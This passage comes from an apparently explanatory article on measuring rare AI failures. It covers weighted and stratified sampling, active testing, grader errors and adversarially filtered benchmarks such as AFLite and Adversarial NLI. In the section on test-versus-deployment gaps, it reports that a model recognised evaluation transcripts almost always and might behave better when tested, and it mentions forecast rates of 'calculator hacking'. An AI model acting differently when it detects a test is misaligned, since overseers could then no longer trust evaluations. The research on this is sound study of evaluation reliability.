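Even these figures make the half-hard design look better than it is. About 95% of the time, none of the 500 ordinary inputs will fail, and the estimate will be about 0.02%. Otherwise it will usually be about 0.22%. When no ordinary input fails, the ordinary results show no variation, so the textbook formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.016% to 0.024%, which excludes the true rate. Zero failures in 500 tests is compatible with an ordinary failure rate of up to 0.6%, so a more careful evaluator would get an upper limit for deployment about 20 times the true rate.

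The best split, known as Neyman allocation, gives each stratum tests in proportion to *W*√(*f*(1 − *f*)), its share multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. This product is 0.00999 for ordinary inputs and 0.0004 for hard ones, so hard inputs should get about 4% of the tests. Hard inputs fail 2,000 times as often as ordinary ones, but because of the square root, the best split samples them only 40 times as densely, compared with about 1,000 times in the half-hard test.

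With the best split, the evaluator needs about 120,000 tests to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the true rate, compared with 333,000 for random sampling. This saving is useful but perhaps smaller than one would hope for from knowing which inputs are hard, because a third of all failures occur on ordinary inputs, where they are very rare. If the evaluator somehow knew that ordinary inputs never caused failures, 1,000 tests on hard inputs would give a standard error of 0.0013%.

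### Effective sample size

Effective sample size is the number of independent, equally weighted cases that would give the same precision as the weighted sample. The usual approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

(Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*²

The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², equals *n* when all the weights are equal and falls quickly when a few are large. In a sample with 999 weights of 1 and one weight of 1,000, it is about 4. Such a large weight can arise when the selection rule gives an input a very low probability but the input is drawn anyway. In this example, that one case carries about half the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the model passed it.

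Kish's formula for effective sample size uses only the weights, not the results. It gives 501 for the half-hard test, as if the hard cases added almost no information, but the standard error in the table equals that of a random sample of 1,500. The formula's figure is too low here because the cases with the most variable results have small weights.

Both effects appear in a system that Pinterest runs daily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how the system estimates the share of views that go to content violating a policy. The system draws each item with probability proportional to its views multiplied by (*s^γ* + *ε*), where *s* is a risk score from another model. The exponent *γ* controls how strongly the sample favors risky items, and the small constant *ε* keeps every item's probability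 above zero, which preserves overlap. In production, sampling by risk as well as views raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold.

Dobi and colleagues also varied *γ* in a simulation with 10,000 labels. Raising *γ* from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, although Kish's measure fell to 8% of the actual sample size. At *γ* = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at *γ* = 1, and Kish's measure fell to about 1%. They recommend the smallest *γ* that yields enough violations to analyze. When they made the risk score less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased, but the intervals widened by 27% and then 63%. An inaccurate risk score therefore does fairly little harm as long as the evaluator knows the sampling probabilities it produced.

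### Active testing

Active testing applies the same idea one case at a time. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) consider an evaluator who has a large pool of unlabelled inputs but can label only a few. At each step the evaluator computes how informative each remaining input would be, turns these values into probabilities, draws an input and obtains its label. Ideally, the probability of drawing each input is proportional to the model's loss on it (a numerical measure of error). Loss times weight is then the same for every input, so a single label would be enough to calculate the exact average. The evaluator doesn't know the losses beforehand, so they estimate them with a surrogate, a second model that predicts the correct answers.

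The correction comes from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). With *N* inputs in the pool and *M* labels to spend, the case drawn at step *m* gets the weight

1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1]

where *q* is the probability with which the evaluator drew it from the *N* − *m* + 1 inputs that remained. If the draw was uniform, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. A case drawn with twice the uniform probability gets a weight of about one half when the pool is large. As *M* approaches *N* the weights all approach 1, since the evaluator has then labelled nearly the whole pool and there is little left to correct.

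Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision on simple image recognition tasks, and about half as many on a harder one. Without the weights, their estimates clearly overstated the model's error. The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. When they relied on a standard network's own uncertainty, the results could be worse than with random sampling. In one experiment, that uncertainty understated the loss on some confident mistakes by orders of magnitude. A different kind of model that took little compute did better because it made different mistakes. Kossen and colleagues also set a minimum selection probability so that no weight could become too large.

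Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation active testing needs enough to make it practical for language models. Their surrogate model learns the task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, is never retrained, and can be much smaller than the model under test. Across four text classification tasks, the typical error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling. They also provide a way to estimate that error from a single run, which earlier versions of active testing lacked. The nominal 95% intervals from this error estimate contained the true error 88% of the time.

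The gains are smaller for models that write out their answers. Liu and colleagues adapted the weighted estimator to this setting and found that it didn't beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The surrogate often gave a low probability to questions on which the larger model was uncertain, and this produced large weights that dominated the estimate. They replaced individual weights with five strata, based on how much a smaller model's ten answers to the same question differed in meaning. This saved 15% to 28% of the labels, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, they compared how they had divided the tests among the strata with the best possible division and found almost no room for improvement.

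Asgari and colleagues show a trade-off between finding failures and estimating how often they occur. When the task was to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing, 200 random tests found about 41 failures and estimated accuracy to within 2.5 percentage points. A method that concentrated on risky inputs found between 71 and 97 failures, depending on the risk measure, but its error was 8.5 to 11.3 points even after correction. The best stratified method had an error of about 2 points but found no more failures than random sampling.

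These language model studies estimate the average over a benchmark or a fixed pool. The estimates describe deployment only if that benchmark or pool is a random sample of deployment traffic.

### Grading errors and wrong weights

Weights also magnify grading errors. In the half-hard test, wrongly failing a single ordinary output adds 0.2 percentage points to a rate of 0.03%. Berrada and colleagues had this problem with a set of film reviews, where active testing with their larger surrogate did poorly. They inspected the 136 cases with the tested model's highest losses and found that about two thirds were mislabelled. The problem disappeared once they removed all 136.

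When failures are rare, false alarms matter much more than missed failures. If a grader wrongly fails one acceptable output in 1,000, the measured rate in the worked example will be about 0.13%, more than four times the true rate. Missing one failure in ten would lower it only to 0.027%. An evaluator who knows the false alarm rate *a* and the share *s* of real failures that the grader catches can correct for both:

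true rate = (measured rate − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

Dobi and colleagues estimate *a* and *s* by having people check a sample drawn with the same design as the main sample, because a grader may make more mistakes on risky material.

The weights can also be wrong. If the evaluator believes that hard inputs make up 1% of traffic when the true share is 0.1%, the reweighted estimate will be 0.21%, seven times the true value. The evaluator can measure this share by sorting inputs, without grading outputs. A classifier run over 100,000 logged inputs would find about 100 hard ones, enough to estimate the share to within about 10% of its true value.

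Estimating a weight for each individual prompt is harder. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) describes training one neural network on the prompts of an existing coding benchmark and another on prompts from the target distribution, then using the ratio of the probabilities they assign to each prompt as its weight. This ratio can be wrong without any sign of it in the results. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) simulates this problem in a different field, the use of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. When the model of the weights was wrong, 95% intervals around the self-normalised estimate contained the true value in 2.9% of runs. Adding a correct model of the outcomes raised coverage to 94%, because such "doubly robust" methods need only one of the two models to be right. With both models wrong, coverage was below 1%.

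No choice of weights helps if the model behaves differently in the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether various transcripts came from an evaluation. It said yes for at least 98.9% of transcripts in every category of traditional test and for 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can recognise a test might behave better in it, and *f(x)* would then differ between the two settings.

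The software around the model can matter as much as the mix of inputs. When OpenAI forecast the behavior of GPT-5.4, its largest error was for calculator hacking, which it predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and observed at 35.2. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with the same model, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

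### The parallel with case-control studies

Epidemiologists studying a rare disease usually don't follow a random sample of the population, because almost nobody in it would fall ill. In a case-control study, they recruit people who have the disease (cases) and people who don't (controls), and ask how many in each group had some exposure, such as smoking. The researchers choose the share of ill people in the study, so that share can't be used to estimate how common the disease is. The study can still show how strongly the exposure is associated with the disease.

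Suppose a test set combines the 300 failures in a million conversations with 300 conversations picked at random from those that passed, and 60% of the failures and 20% of the passes were long conversations. The odds ratio is (0.6/0.4) / (0.2/0.8) = 6. It would be the same with 3,000 passes instead of 300, because the number of passes cancels out of the odds. When failures are rare, the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the failure rates, so the model fails about six times as often in long conversations as in short ones. For the same reason, oversampling failures changes only the constant term in logistic regression, a standard model of how the odds of failure depend on several features at once.

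To recover the failure rate, the evaluator needs the sampling fractions. Here the sample includes every failure, while each pass represents about 3,300 others, so weighting accordingly gives the original rate of 0.03%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a similar design to check a model that flags mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes. Its sample heavily favors reports with model probabilities between 0.30 and 0.95, where mistakes are most likely, and includes only 25 reports from below 0.30. Weighting each report by the inverse of its inclusion probability restores the proportions, but each of those 25 reports then represents a twenty-fifth of all reports below 0.30, so a single missed pregnancy among them would change the result a lot.

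Most hard-case sets lack the controls that a case-control study needs. The builders kept the failures and discarded the passes, so nobody can tell whether long conversations, for example, are common among the failures because they are risky or because they are common everywhere. The cases must also be typical of failures in general. If a red team worked mainly on long conversations, the odds ratio for long conversations will be too high, even with controls added.

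### Inputs that have no usable weight

Nobody can state the inclusion probability of a hand-written prompt, which is the chance that a particular tester would think of that exact wording. The prompt's probability in deployment is equally hard to determine. An evaluator can replace such prompts with real conversations of the same kind, or assume that the model fails equally often on both, in which case the validity of the deployment estimate depends entirely on that assumption.

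Optimised prompts that no ordinary user would send have almost no weight, so a test made entirely of them could have a 100% failure rate and add almost nothing to the estimated failure rate in ordinary use.

The reverse case is an input that occurs in deployment but had no chance of being tested. Its weight would be *p(x)* divided by zero, and it never appears in the sample to receive a weight anyway. Kish's effective sample size gives no warning of the gap, because it depends only on the cases that were drawn. (Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, state the equivalent condition for methods that reweight a model's outputs instead of its inputs.)

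### Bounds without overlap

When tests cover only part of deployment, the evaluator can still calculate limits. Let *c* be the share of deployment that the tests represent and *f* the failure rate there. If *g* is the unknown failure rate in the rest, the overall rate is *cf* + (1 − *c*)*g*. Since *g* must lie between 0 and 1, the overall rate lies between

*cf* and *cf* + 1 − *c*.

For the successor model with the new web tool, the tests represented 95% of traffic, and the failure rate on that traffic was 0.01%. The bounds on the overall failure rate are 0.0095% and 5.01%, and the true rate of 0.11% lies between them. The upper bound comes almost entirely from the untested 5%. Getting it below 0.1% would require tests that represent at least 99.91% of traffic.

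An evaluator can narrow the range by making an assumption about *g*. If the evaluator assumes that the model fails at most ten times as often on untested inputs as on tested ones, the upper bound is about 0.015%. Here that bound would be too low by a factor of seven, because the model misuses the new tool 200 times as often as it fails elsewhere.

By the same formula, a test of hard inputs alone establishes little about the overall rate. With *c* = 0.1% and *f* = 20%, the deployment rate is between 0.02% and 99.92%. The lower bound is still useful because it holds however well the model behaves on other inputs. If one model does better than another on the tested share, it is certain to be better overall only if the gap between their rates there, multiplied by *c*, is larger than 1 − *c*.

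Real evaluations leave out parts of deployment. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside developers' software and conversations with file attachments, among other things. They describe their results as most representative of the remaining traffic. They don't report what share of total traffic remained, so a reader cannot calculate the bounds for OpenAI's products as a whole.

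### A target that moves

All of these formulas treat *p(x)* as fixed, but it describes traffic from a past period. Williams and colleagues note that it can change for reasons such as new applications, world events and seasonal habits. For the typical category of misbehavior they tracked, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of this. They suggest that using only the most recent traffic would probably have improved their forecasts.

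The model can also change the traffic. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats users and the model as a two-sided system in which the model's behavior influences which tasks people bring to it next. Suppose an update to the model in the worked example halves its failure rate on hard inputs to 10%, and users respond by bringing it three times as many hard tasks. Reweighting the new test results to the old traffic would predict a fall in the overall failure rate from 0.03% to 0.02%. The actual rate would rise to 0.04%, even though the model is no worse on any kind of input.

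The connection is tighter with attackers, because they look for inputs on which the model fails and send more of them. Weights from last month's traffic give the failure rate under last month's attacks. If attackers control 0.1% of traffic and discover a prompt that always works, the overall failure rate in the worked example will rise from 0.03% to about 0.13%. A deliberate search for failures is more useful for attackers' traffic than a reweighted average.

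## Experiments with test sets filtered against a model

If evaluators build a test from cases that are hard for one model, every model's score should fall, and that model's should fall furthest. Around 2020, researchers began to measure these effects by taking an ordinary test set, removing the cases that were easy for a chosen model, and scoring many models on the rest. The models they used are tiny by current standards, so the scores are out of date. The best of these experiments are still informative about the effect of selection, because they kept the models and the pool of cases fixed and changed only the filter.

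### The AFLite filter

Most of these experiments use a task called natural language inference. A model reads a passage and a sentence called the hypothesis, then decides whether the passage implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing scores about 33%. SNLI and MNLI, two large collections of such questions, were standard tests at the time.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) gave the first detailed account of AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy questions from a dataset. The evaluator picks a model, called the adversary, to determine which questions count as easy. A copy of the adversary, trained on a small part of the data, converts each question into a list of numbers. AFLite then splits the questions at random dozens of times. Each time, it trains a simple classifier on one part and uses it to predict the answers to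 the rest. A question's predictability score is the share of the predictions for it that are correct. AFLite removes the questions with the highest scores, provided they reach a threshold such as 75%, and repeats the process on the rest until few questions reach the threshold.

When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI using RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, as the adversary, RoBERTa's own accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. They filtered the training questions as well as the test questions, so part of this drop may come from the change in training data.

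Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, changed the procedure to filter only the test set. They trained the simple classifiers on training questions alone, used them to filter the test questions, and trained every model they evaluated on the full training set. They used each of 18 models, ranging from 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, as the adversary in turn, and scored all 18 on each resulting test set. They did this for SNLI, MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, and averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

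In most cases, the first pass removed more than half of the test questions. Filtering with a stronger adversary produced a harder test. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest model, a large DeBERTa. Scores on the commonsense tests fell less, and most models stayed far above chance. Phang and colleagues suspect that these tests were harder for the models to begin with, so the simple classifiers were worse at spotting the easy questions.

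The weakest models were a partial exception, doing slightly better on three of the four tests as the adversary got stronger. One explanation is that weak models rely on crude rules of thumb, and filtering against a weak adversary leaves the questions on which those rules fail. A stronger adversary answers those questions correctly, so the filter removes them. Which questions count as hard therefore depends on the model used to find them.

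### What the choice of adversary does to rankings

The ranking of the 18 models changed with the adversary. On the commonsense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but on SNLI and MNLI the strongest adversaries badly distorted the ranking. Some of this was noise, since all the models scored between roughly 35% and 45% on those versions and a few questions could move a model several places.

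Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the version filtered with that same model. No model rose, and all but the weakest, which was already last, dropped several places. Noise alone should have moved some models up and others down. The team had trained the filtering copy and the tested copy separately for the task, starting from the same pretrained model. The handicap therefore comes from the shared base model, and a developer can't remove it by training a new copy for the task. A successor built on the same base would probably inherit some of it.

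The figures from Le Bras and colleagues give an idea of its size. RoBERTa beat BERT, an older model, by 1.3 points on the full SNLI test. Its lead was 9.6 points on the data filtered with BERT but only 5.6 on the data filtered with RoBERTa. RoBERTa came first both times, so the choice of adversary changed the margin without changing the order. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Le Bras and colleagues compared only a few models of clearly different strength. In the later study, the six best models were within 1.2 points of each other on the full MNLI test, and a handicap of a few points is easily enough to reorder them. (Contested pairs raise a similar problem for rankings of reward models.)

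### Questions on which people disagree

Five people labelled each test question in SNLI and MNLI, and a question entered the test only if at least three of them agreed, so average agreement could not fall below 60%. It was 88.5% on the full MNLI test and about 91% among the questions removed in the first pass, whichever model did the filtering. Among the questions that remained after filtering with the strongest adversary, it was 73.2%. The figures for SNLI were nearly the same. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

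The problem of mislabeled questions is likely to get worse as models improve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong labels, so a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If the model fails 10% of the correctly labeled questions, the mislabeled ones make up about a sixth of its apparent failures. If it fails only 1%, they make up about two thirds.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Physicists reviewed questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. In three benchmarks drawn from public sources, only four of the 152 cases they reviewed were mistakes by the model. The rest were flawed questions, wrong reference answers, or correct answers that the automatic grader had rejected. A test set built from these failures would have measured almost nothing about the model's physics ability.

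The audit also introduced a selection effect. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, excluding the flawed ones raised Sol's average score from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the physicists checked only questions that Sol had failed, so they left in any flawed questions that only other models had failed. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 47.0% before the audit, about level with Sol, and 75.7% afterwards, three points behind. The design favors Sol, though some of that gap may be real.

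### Adversarial NLI

People can also write new questions against a model, which researchers call model-in-the-loop collection. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and a target answer, and asked for a hypothesis that the model would get wrong. Writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Other people then checked the hypotheses that the model got wrong, and the test sets contain only confirmed errors.

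The adversary in round 1 was BERT. Rounds 2 and 3 used groups of RoBERTa models that had also trained on the data from earlier rounds. The results for a BERT and a RoBERTa trained on the same data, SNLI and MNLI, show what the change of adversary did:

| Test | Adversary | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | none | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| MNLI | none | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
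| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

BERT scores zero in round 1 because that test consists of questions it got wrong. RoBERTa does better than BERT on both ordinary tests and much better in round 1, but worse in rounds 2 and 3, where the writers worked against RoBERTa. With about 1,000 questions per test, the gap in round 2 could be chance, but the gap in round 3 is too large for that. The rounds also use different passages, so this comparison is less clean than the AFLite experiments. Still, random guessing would have beaten both models in rounds 2 and 3, which is a strange result for a test of ability.

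The selection can also make an improved model look worse. When Nie and colleagues added the round 1 data to the training of another RoBERTa, its score rose from 54.0% to 68.7% on round 1 and very slightly on SNLI and MNLI. Its round 2 score fell from 24.2% to 19.3% because the round 2 writers had been trying to fool this version. It scored above zero only because the writers faced several copies trained with different random seeds. A new copy fails less often than the one the writer faced, because of regression to the mean, but still scores far below chance.

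Nie and colleagues also recorded how many hypotheses people wrote in total, which most builders of hard-case sets don't report. BERT made confirmed errors on 18.3% of all hypotheses in round 1, and the stronger models in round 2 made them on 8.1%. The drop shows progress between the adversary models that isn't visible in the test scores, though the rates come from people who were trying to fool a model and could see how close they were. Across all rounds, checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors, so a set built without that check would have had many doubtful labels.

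Phang and colleagues ran their own models on Adversarial NLI and on AdversarialQA, a reading comprehension set that other researchers had collected against three models. Both sets were hard for every model, and RoBERTa scored well below chance in rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI. The team drew only tentative conclusions because they had tested only two of the adversaries. In a later version of the study, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added a method that makes small changes to existing questions until a model fails. This method also produced harder tests, and the rankings could again depend heavily on the adversary.

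### How ImageNet's replacement became harder by accident

Selection can make a test harder even when nobody intends it to. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They followed the original procedure as closely as possible to find out whether almost a decade of reuse had inflated the old scores. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. The better models also lost slightly less accuracy than the others, whereas overfitting to the old test should have made them lose more.

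The way Recht and colleagues chose the images turned out to matter a great deal. They had shown annotators grids of photographs and asked them to pick those containing a given object. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who picked it. From the same pool of candidates, the team built three test sets:

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
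|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The team had reviewed all three sets by hand to remove incorrect images, yet accuracy varied by 14 points across them. The result on the first set, the matched one, is puzzling because the original images had an average frequency of 0.71 with the same annotators, so the matched set should have been no harder than the original.

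Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attributed most of the accuracy drop to how the new images were matched to the originals. Recht and colleagues had measured each image's selection frequency with only about ten annotators, so the measurements were noisy. The original images had already passed a quality filter, while the new candidates came straight from Flickr and included many unclear ones. A new image that eight out of ten annotators picked was therefore more likely than an original image with the same result to be a mediocre image that had scored well by chance. Because of regression to the mean, it would probably score lower with other annotators.

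Engstrom and colleagues also give a simple model of the bias. Suppose the true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the candidate pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in the original test. After matching on the picks of *n* annotators, a share

*n* / (*n* + α + β)

of the new test has the intended distribution, and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered pool. If α and β are both 2 and *n* is 10, that share is 71%. The pool's true average is then 50% and the original test's is 60%. The new test appears to average 60% as well, but its true average is about 57%. More annotators reduce the bias, but no finite number eliminates it.

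To check this on the real images, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new annotators judge each one. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were in fact less clear. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the team screened its annotators. Reweighting the new images to match the original ones on these better measurements reduced the accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Estimates from 40 annotators are still somewhat noisy, so the team tried two corrections. The jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one annotator at a time, reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

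By the last estimate, noisy selection accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 69%. The true share could be higher. The model behind this estimate does not account for some annotators picking more images than others. The original images had also satisfied two groups of annotators, years apart and perhaps with different standards, while the new images had satisfied only the second. After the correction, there was no longer clear evidence that better models lost less accuracy.

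No model was used to choose these images, and the rankings held. This fits the view that filtered rankings are unfair because of the adversary. However, the image scores also stayed well above the floor, where small differences would have been hard to distinguish from noise.

### The case for filtering

Le Bras and colleagues removed predictable questions because many benchmarks contain shortcuts, accidental patterns that reveal the answer to a model that hasn't learned the task. A RoBERTa model that sees only the hypothesis, never the passage, gets 72.0% on SNLI before filtering and 48.5% after. In an artificial dataset, the team gave 75% of the points an extra feature that revealed their class, so even a linear model could do well. After AFLite removed many of these points, the linear model failed again, but a more flexible model still solved the task.

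Filtering also produced better training data. On one part of a test designed to catch models that rely on superficial word overlap, RoBERTa scored 46.3% when trained on a filtered third of SNLI and 28.2% when trained on all of it. This is probably the best evidence that the filter removes shortcuts from real data.

A test set filtered with AFLite isn't necessarily a good test. AFLite can't distinguish questions that a model solves by a shortcut from questions that are simply easy, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove the easy ones. After filtering, human accuracy on SNLI also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

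The other argument for filtering is that it restores room to measure progress, but that room is only useful if better models score higher on the filtered test. RoBERTa scored above people on the full SNLI test and 15 points below them on the filtered one. On the full MNLI test, the 18 models' scores ranged from 60% to 91%, although the top eight were within 2.5 points of each other. After the strongest filter, all 18 were within about 10 points of each other, and their ranking depended on which model was the adversary.

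In the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman, a co-author of the 18-model study, calls the method "unfixably broken as a way of creating benchmark test sets". Builders could give even people a score of zero by collecting questions that people get wrong, so a score on such a test can't measure competence, and humans' apparent lead over models depends on whose mistakes the builders collected. Bowman would rather have careful workers write a representative sample of difficult material and check it thoroughly, even if the test is small.

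He does think adversarial data is useful for training, for comparing the robustness of a known set of models, and for studying how models fail. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) studied model failures by labeling the Adversarial NLI development sets by hand according to the kind of reasoning each question needs.

Phang and colleagues are less pessimistic and think adversarial tests can work if evaluators score a wide range of models and don't use the adversary's own score to judge how hard the test is. Filtering with several different adversaries might spread the handicap more evenly, but it would still favor questions on which people disagree. The experiments by Phang and colleagues support Bowman on tests filtered against a single strong model, because the rankings were unstable even among models unconnected to the adversary.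 Leaving the adversary out of the comparison is therefore not enough.

### Measuring whether a test is still adversarial

A test written to defeat the models of 2020 may be easy for later ones. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore, which asks whether skilled people still do better on a test than skilled models. They collect answers from both and fit a model from educational testing known as item response theory. Each person or AI model has a skill *β*, and each question has a difficulty *θ* and a discrimination *γ*, which is how sharply success depends on skill:

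P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*β* − *θ*)))

The margin *μ* is this probability for a typical above-average person minus the probability for a typical above-average AI model. A question's AdvScore is

*μ* / (1 + *δ*) × (1 + *κ*)

where *δ* measures how much the chance of success varies among the most skilled people, as a sign of ambiguity, and *κ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the question reveals about skill. A dataset's score is the average over its questions. A negative score means that the models do better than the people.

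Sung and colleagues applied this to four question sets, using AI models released up to 2024. TrickMe was the most adversarial set in 2020, but its score fell sharply, to 0.13. The scores for FM2 and Bamboogle had been negative since 2022 and ended at −0.07 and −0.21. AdvQA, the team's own set, had the highest score, 0.31, and the smallest decline.

AdvQA's first place is weak evidence that its questions are better. The team rewarded the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores, and expert trivia teams answered AdvQA while only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle, which could widen the human lead on AdvQA and shrink it on Bamboogle. The penalty for ambiguity is also mild. Since *δ* is an average deviation between probabilities, it can't exceed 0.5, so the penalty lowers a question's score by at most a third. The decline of the older sets is more convincing, because the human answers stayed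 the same while the AI models changed. Evaluators could repeat the calculation with current models if they have human answers to the same questions.

### Recovering the original score

Phang and colleagues changed only the adversary between tests, so the selection itself caused the differences in scores and rankings. Estimating performance on the original mix of questions from a filtered score is a separate problem. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo address it in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* by stratifying by difficulty, and they show with image recognition tests that this can work.

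As in any stratified estimate, the cases at each difficulty level must be a random sample of the original cases at that level. AFLite violates this condition because, among questions that are equally hard for models in general, it keeps the ones that are hard for the adversary. An evaluator who saved the removed questions can restore them, but Adversarial NLI has no such questions because its writers invented the hypotheses to fool a particular model.

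Even a perfect correction for the filtering would recover only the score on the original benchmark. For SNLI, that score is accuracy on short sentences from image captions, paired with hypotheses that crowdworkers wrote for the test. These pairs weren't sampled from a deployed system's traffic, so neither RoBERTa's 92.6% on the full test set nor its 62.6% on the filtered one measures its accuracy in deployment.

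## Reward model tests built from contested comparisons

Filtering against a single model keeps the cases that are hard for that model. Tests of reward models sometimes use contested pairs instead, where reward models or human annotators disagree about which of two responses is better. This saves labels, because a pair on which two reward models agree can't show which model is better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, used this approach to compare 11 image classifiers. They ran the classifiers on 168,000 unlabelled photographs and asked people to label only those on which two classifiers' answers differed most. They wanted to falsify a classifier by finding its worst mistakes, not to estimate its accuracy.

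### The discrepancy competition

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, adapted this method to test ten public reward models. They collected prompts from six standard benchmarks and automatically rewrote them into harder variants, partly to avoid prompts the reward models had seen in training. For each of 1,000 prompts, five language models drawn at random from a set of 20 wrote one response each. Five responses make ten pairs, so the pool contained 10,000.

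Every reward model then scored every response. Reward models use different scales, so Luo and colleagues rescaled each one's scores to run from 0 to 1:

*s′* = (*s* − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The lowest and highest scores are those the reward model gave anywhere in the pool. For reward models A and B and a pair of responses *a₁* and *a₂*, the discrepancy is

| [*s′*_A(*a₁*) − *s′*_A(*a₂*)] − [*s′*_B(*a₁*) − *s′*_B(*a₂*)] |

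The discrepancy between reward models A and B is large when A strongly prefers one response and B strongly prefers the other. Ten reward models form 45 matchups, and for each matchup the researchers kept the ten response pairs with the greatest discrepancy, for 450 cases in all. A single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged which response in each case was better. A reward model wins a case if it prefers the response the judge chose and its rival doesn't.

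A Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking. It gives each reward model *i* a strength *ξᵢ*, assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*ξᵢ* − *ξⱼ*)))

and finds the strengths that make the observed wins most probable.

The reward models' rates of agreement with the judge ranged from 91.6% down to 24.9%. Seven of the ten also appear among the top entries on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark with fixed labels, and the two orders have little in common:

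| Reward model | Agreement with the judge | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% | 75.8% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 76.7% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 73.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% | 73.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 78.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 84.1% |

The reward model that came last in the competition ranks first on RewardBench 2. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed benchmarks may overestimate its robustness.

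### Why the agreement rates average 50%

An agreement rate of 24.9% sounds like a reward model that is wrong three times out of four, but the figure isn't an accuracy in use. As on any set of disagreements, the two rivals' rates in each contest add up to 100%, however good both are. Each of the ten took part in nine contests of ten cases. Their overall rates therefore count equally and must average 50%, and the published figures average 49.9%. (The selection rule doesn't strictly require opposite preferences. A pair can also have a large discrepancy if both reward models prefer the same response, one strongly and one barely, and this may explain the missing tenth of a point.)

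Luo and colleagues describe the agreement rate as a measure of "absolute reliability on contentious samples", but a model's rate depends on which other models it is compared with. Adding ten reward models that always lose to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B would raise that model's rate from 25% to about 64%.

### What a random sample of disagreements identifies

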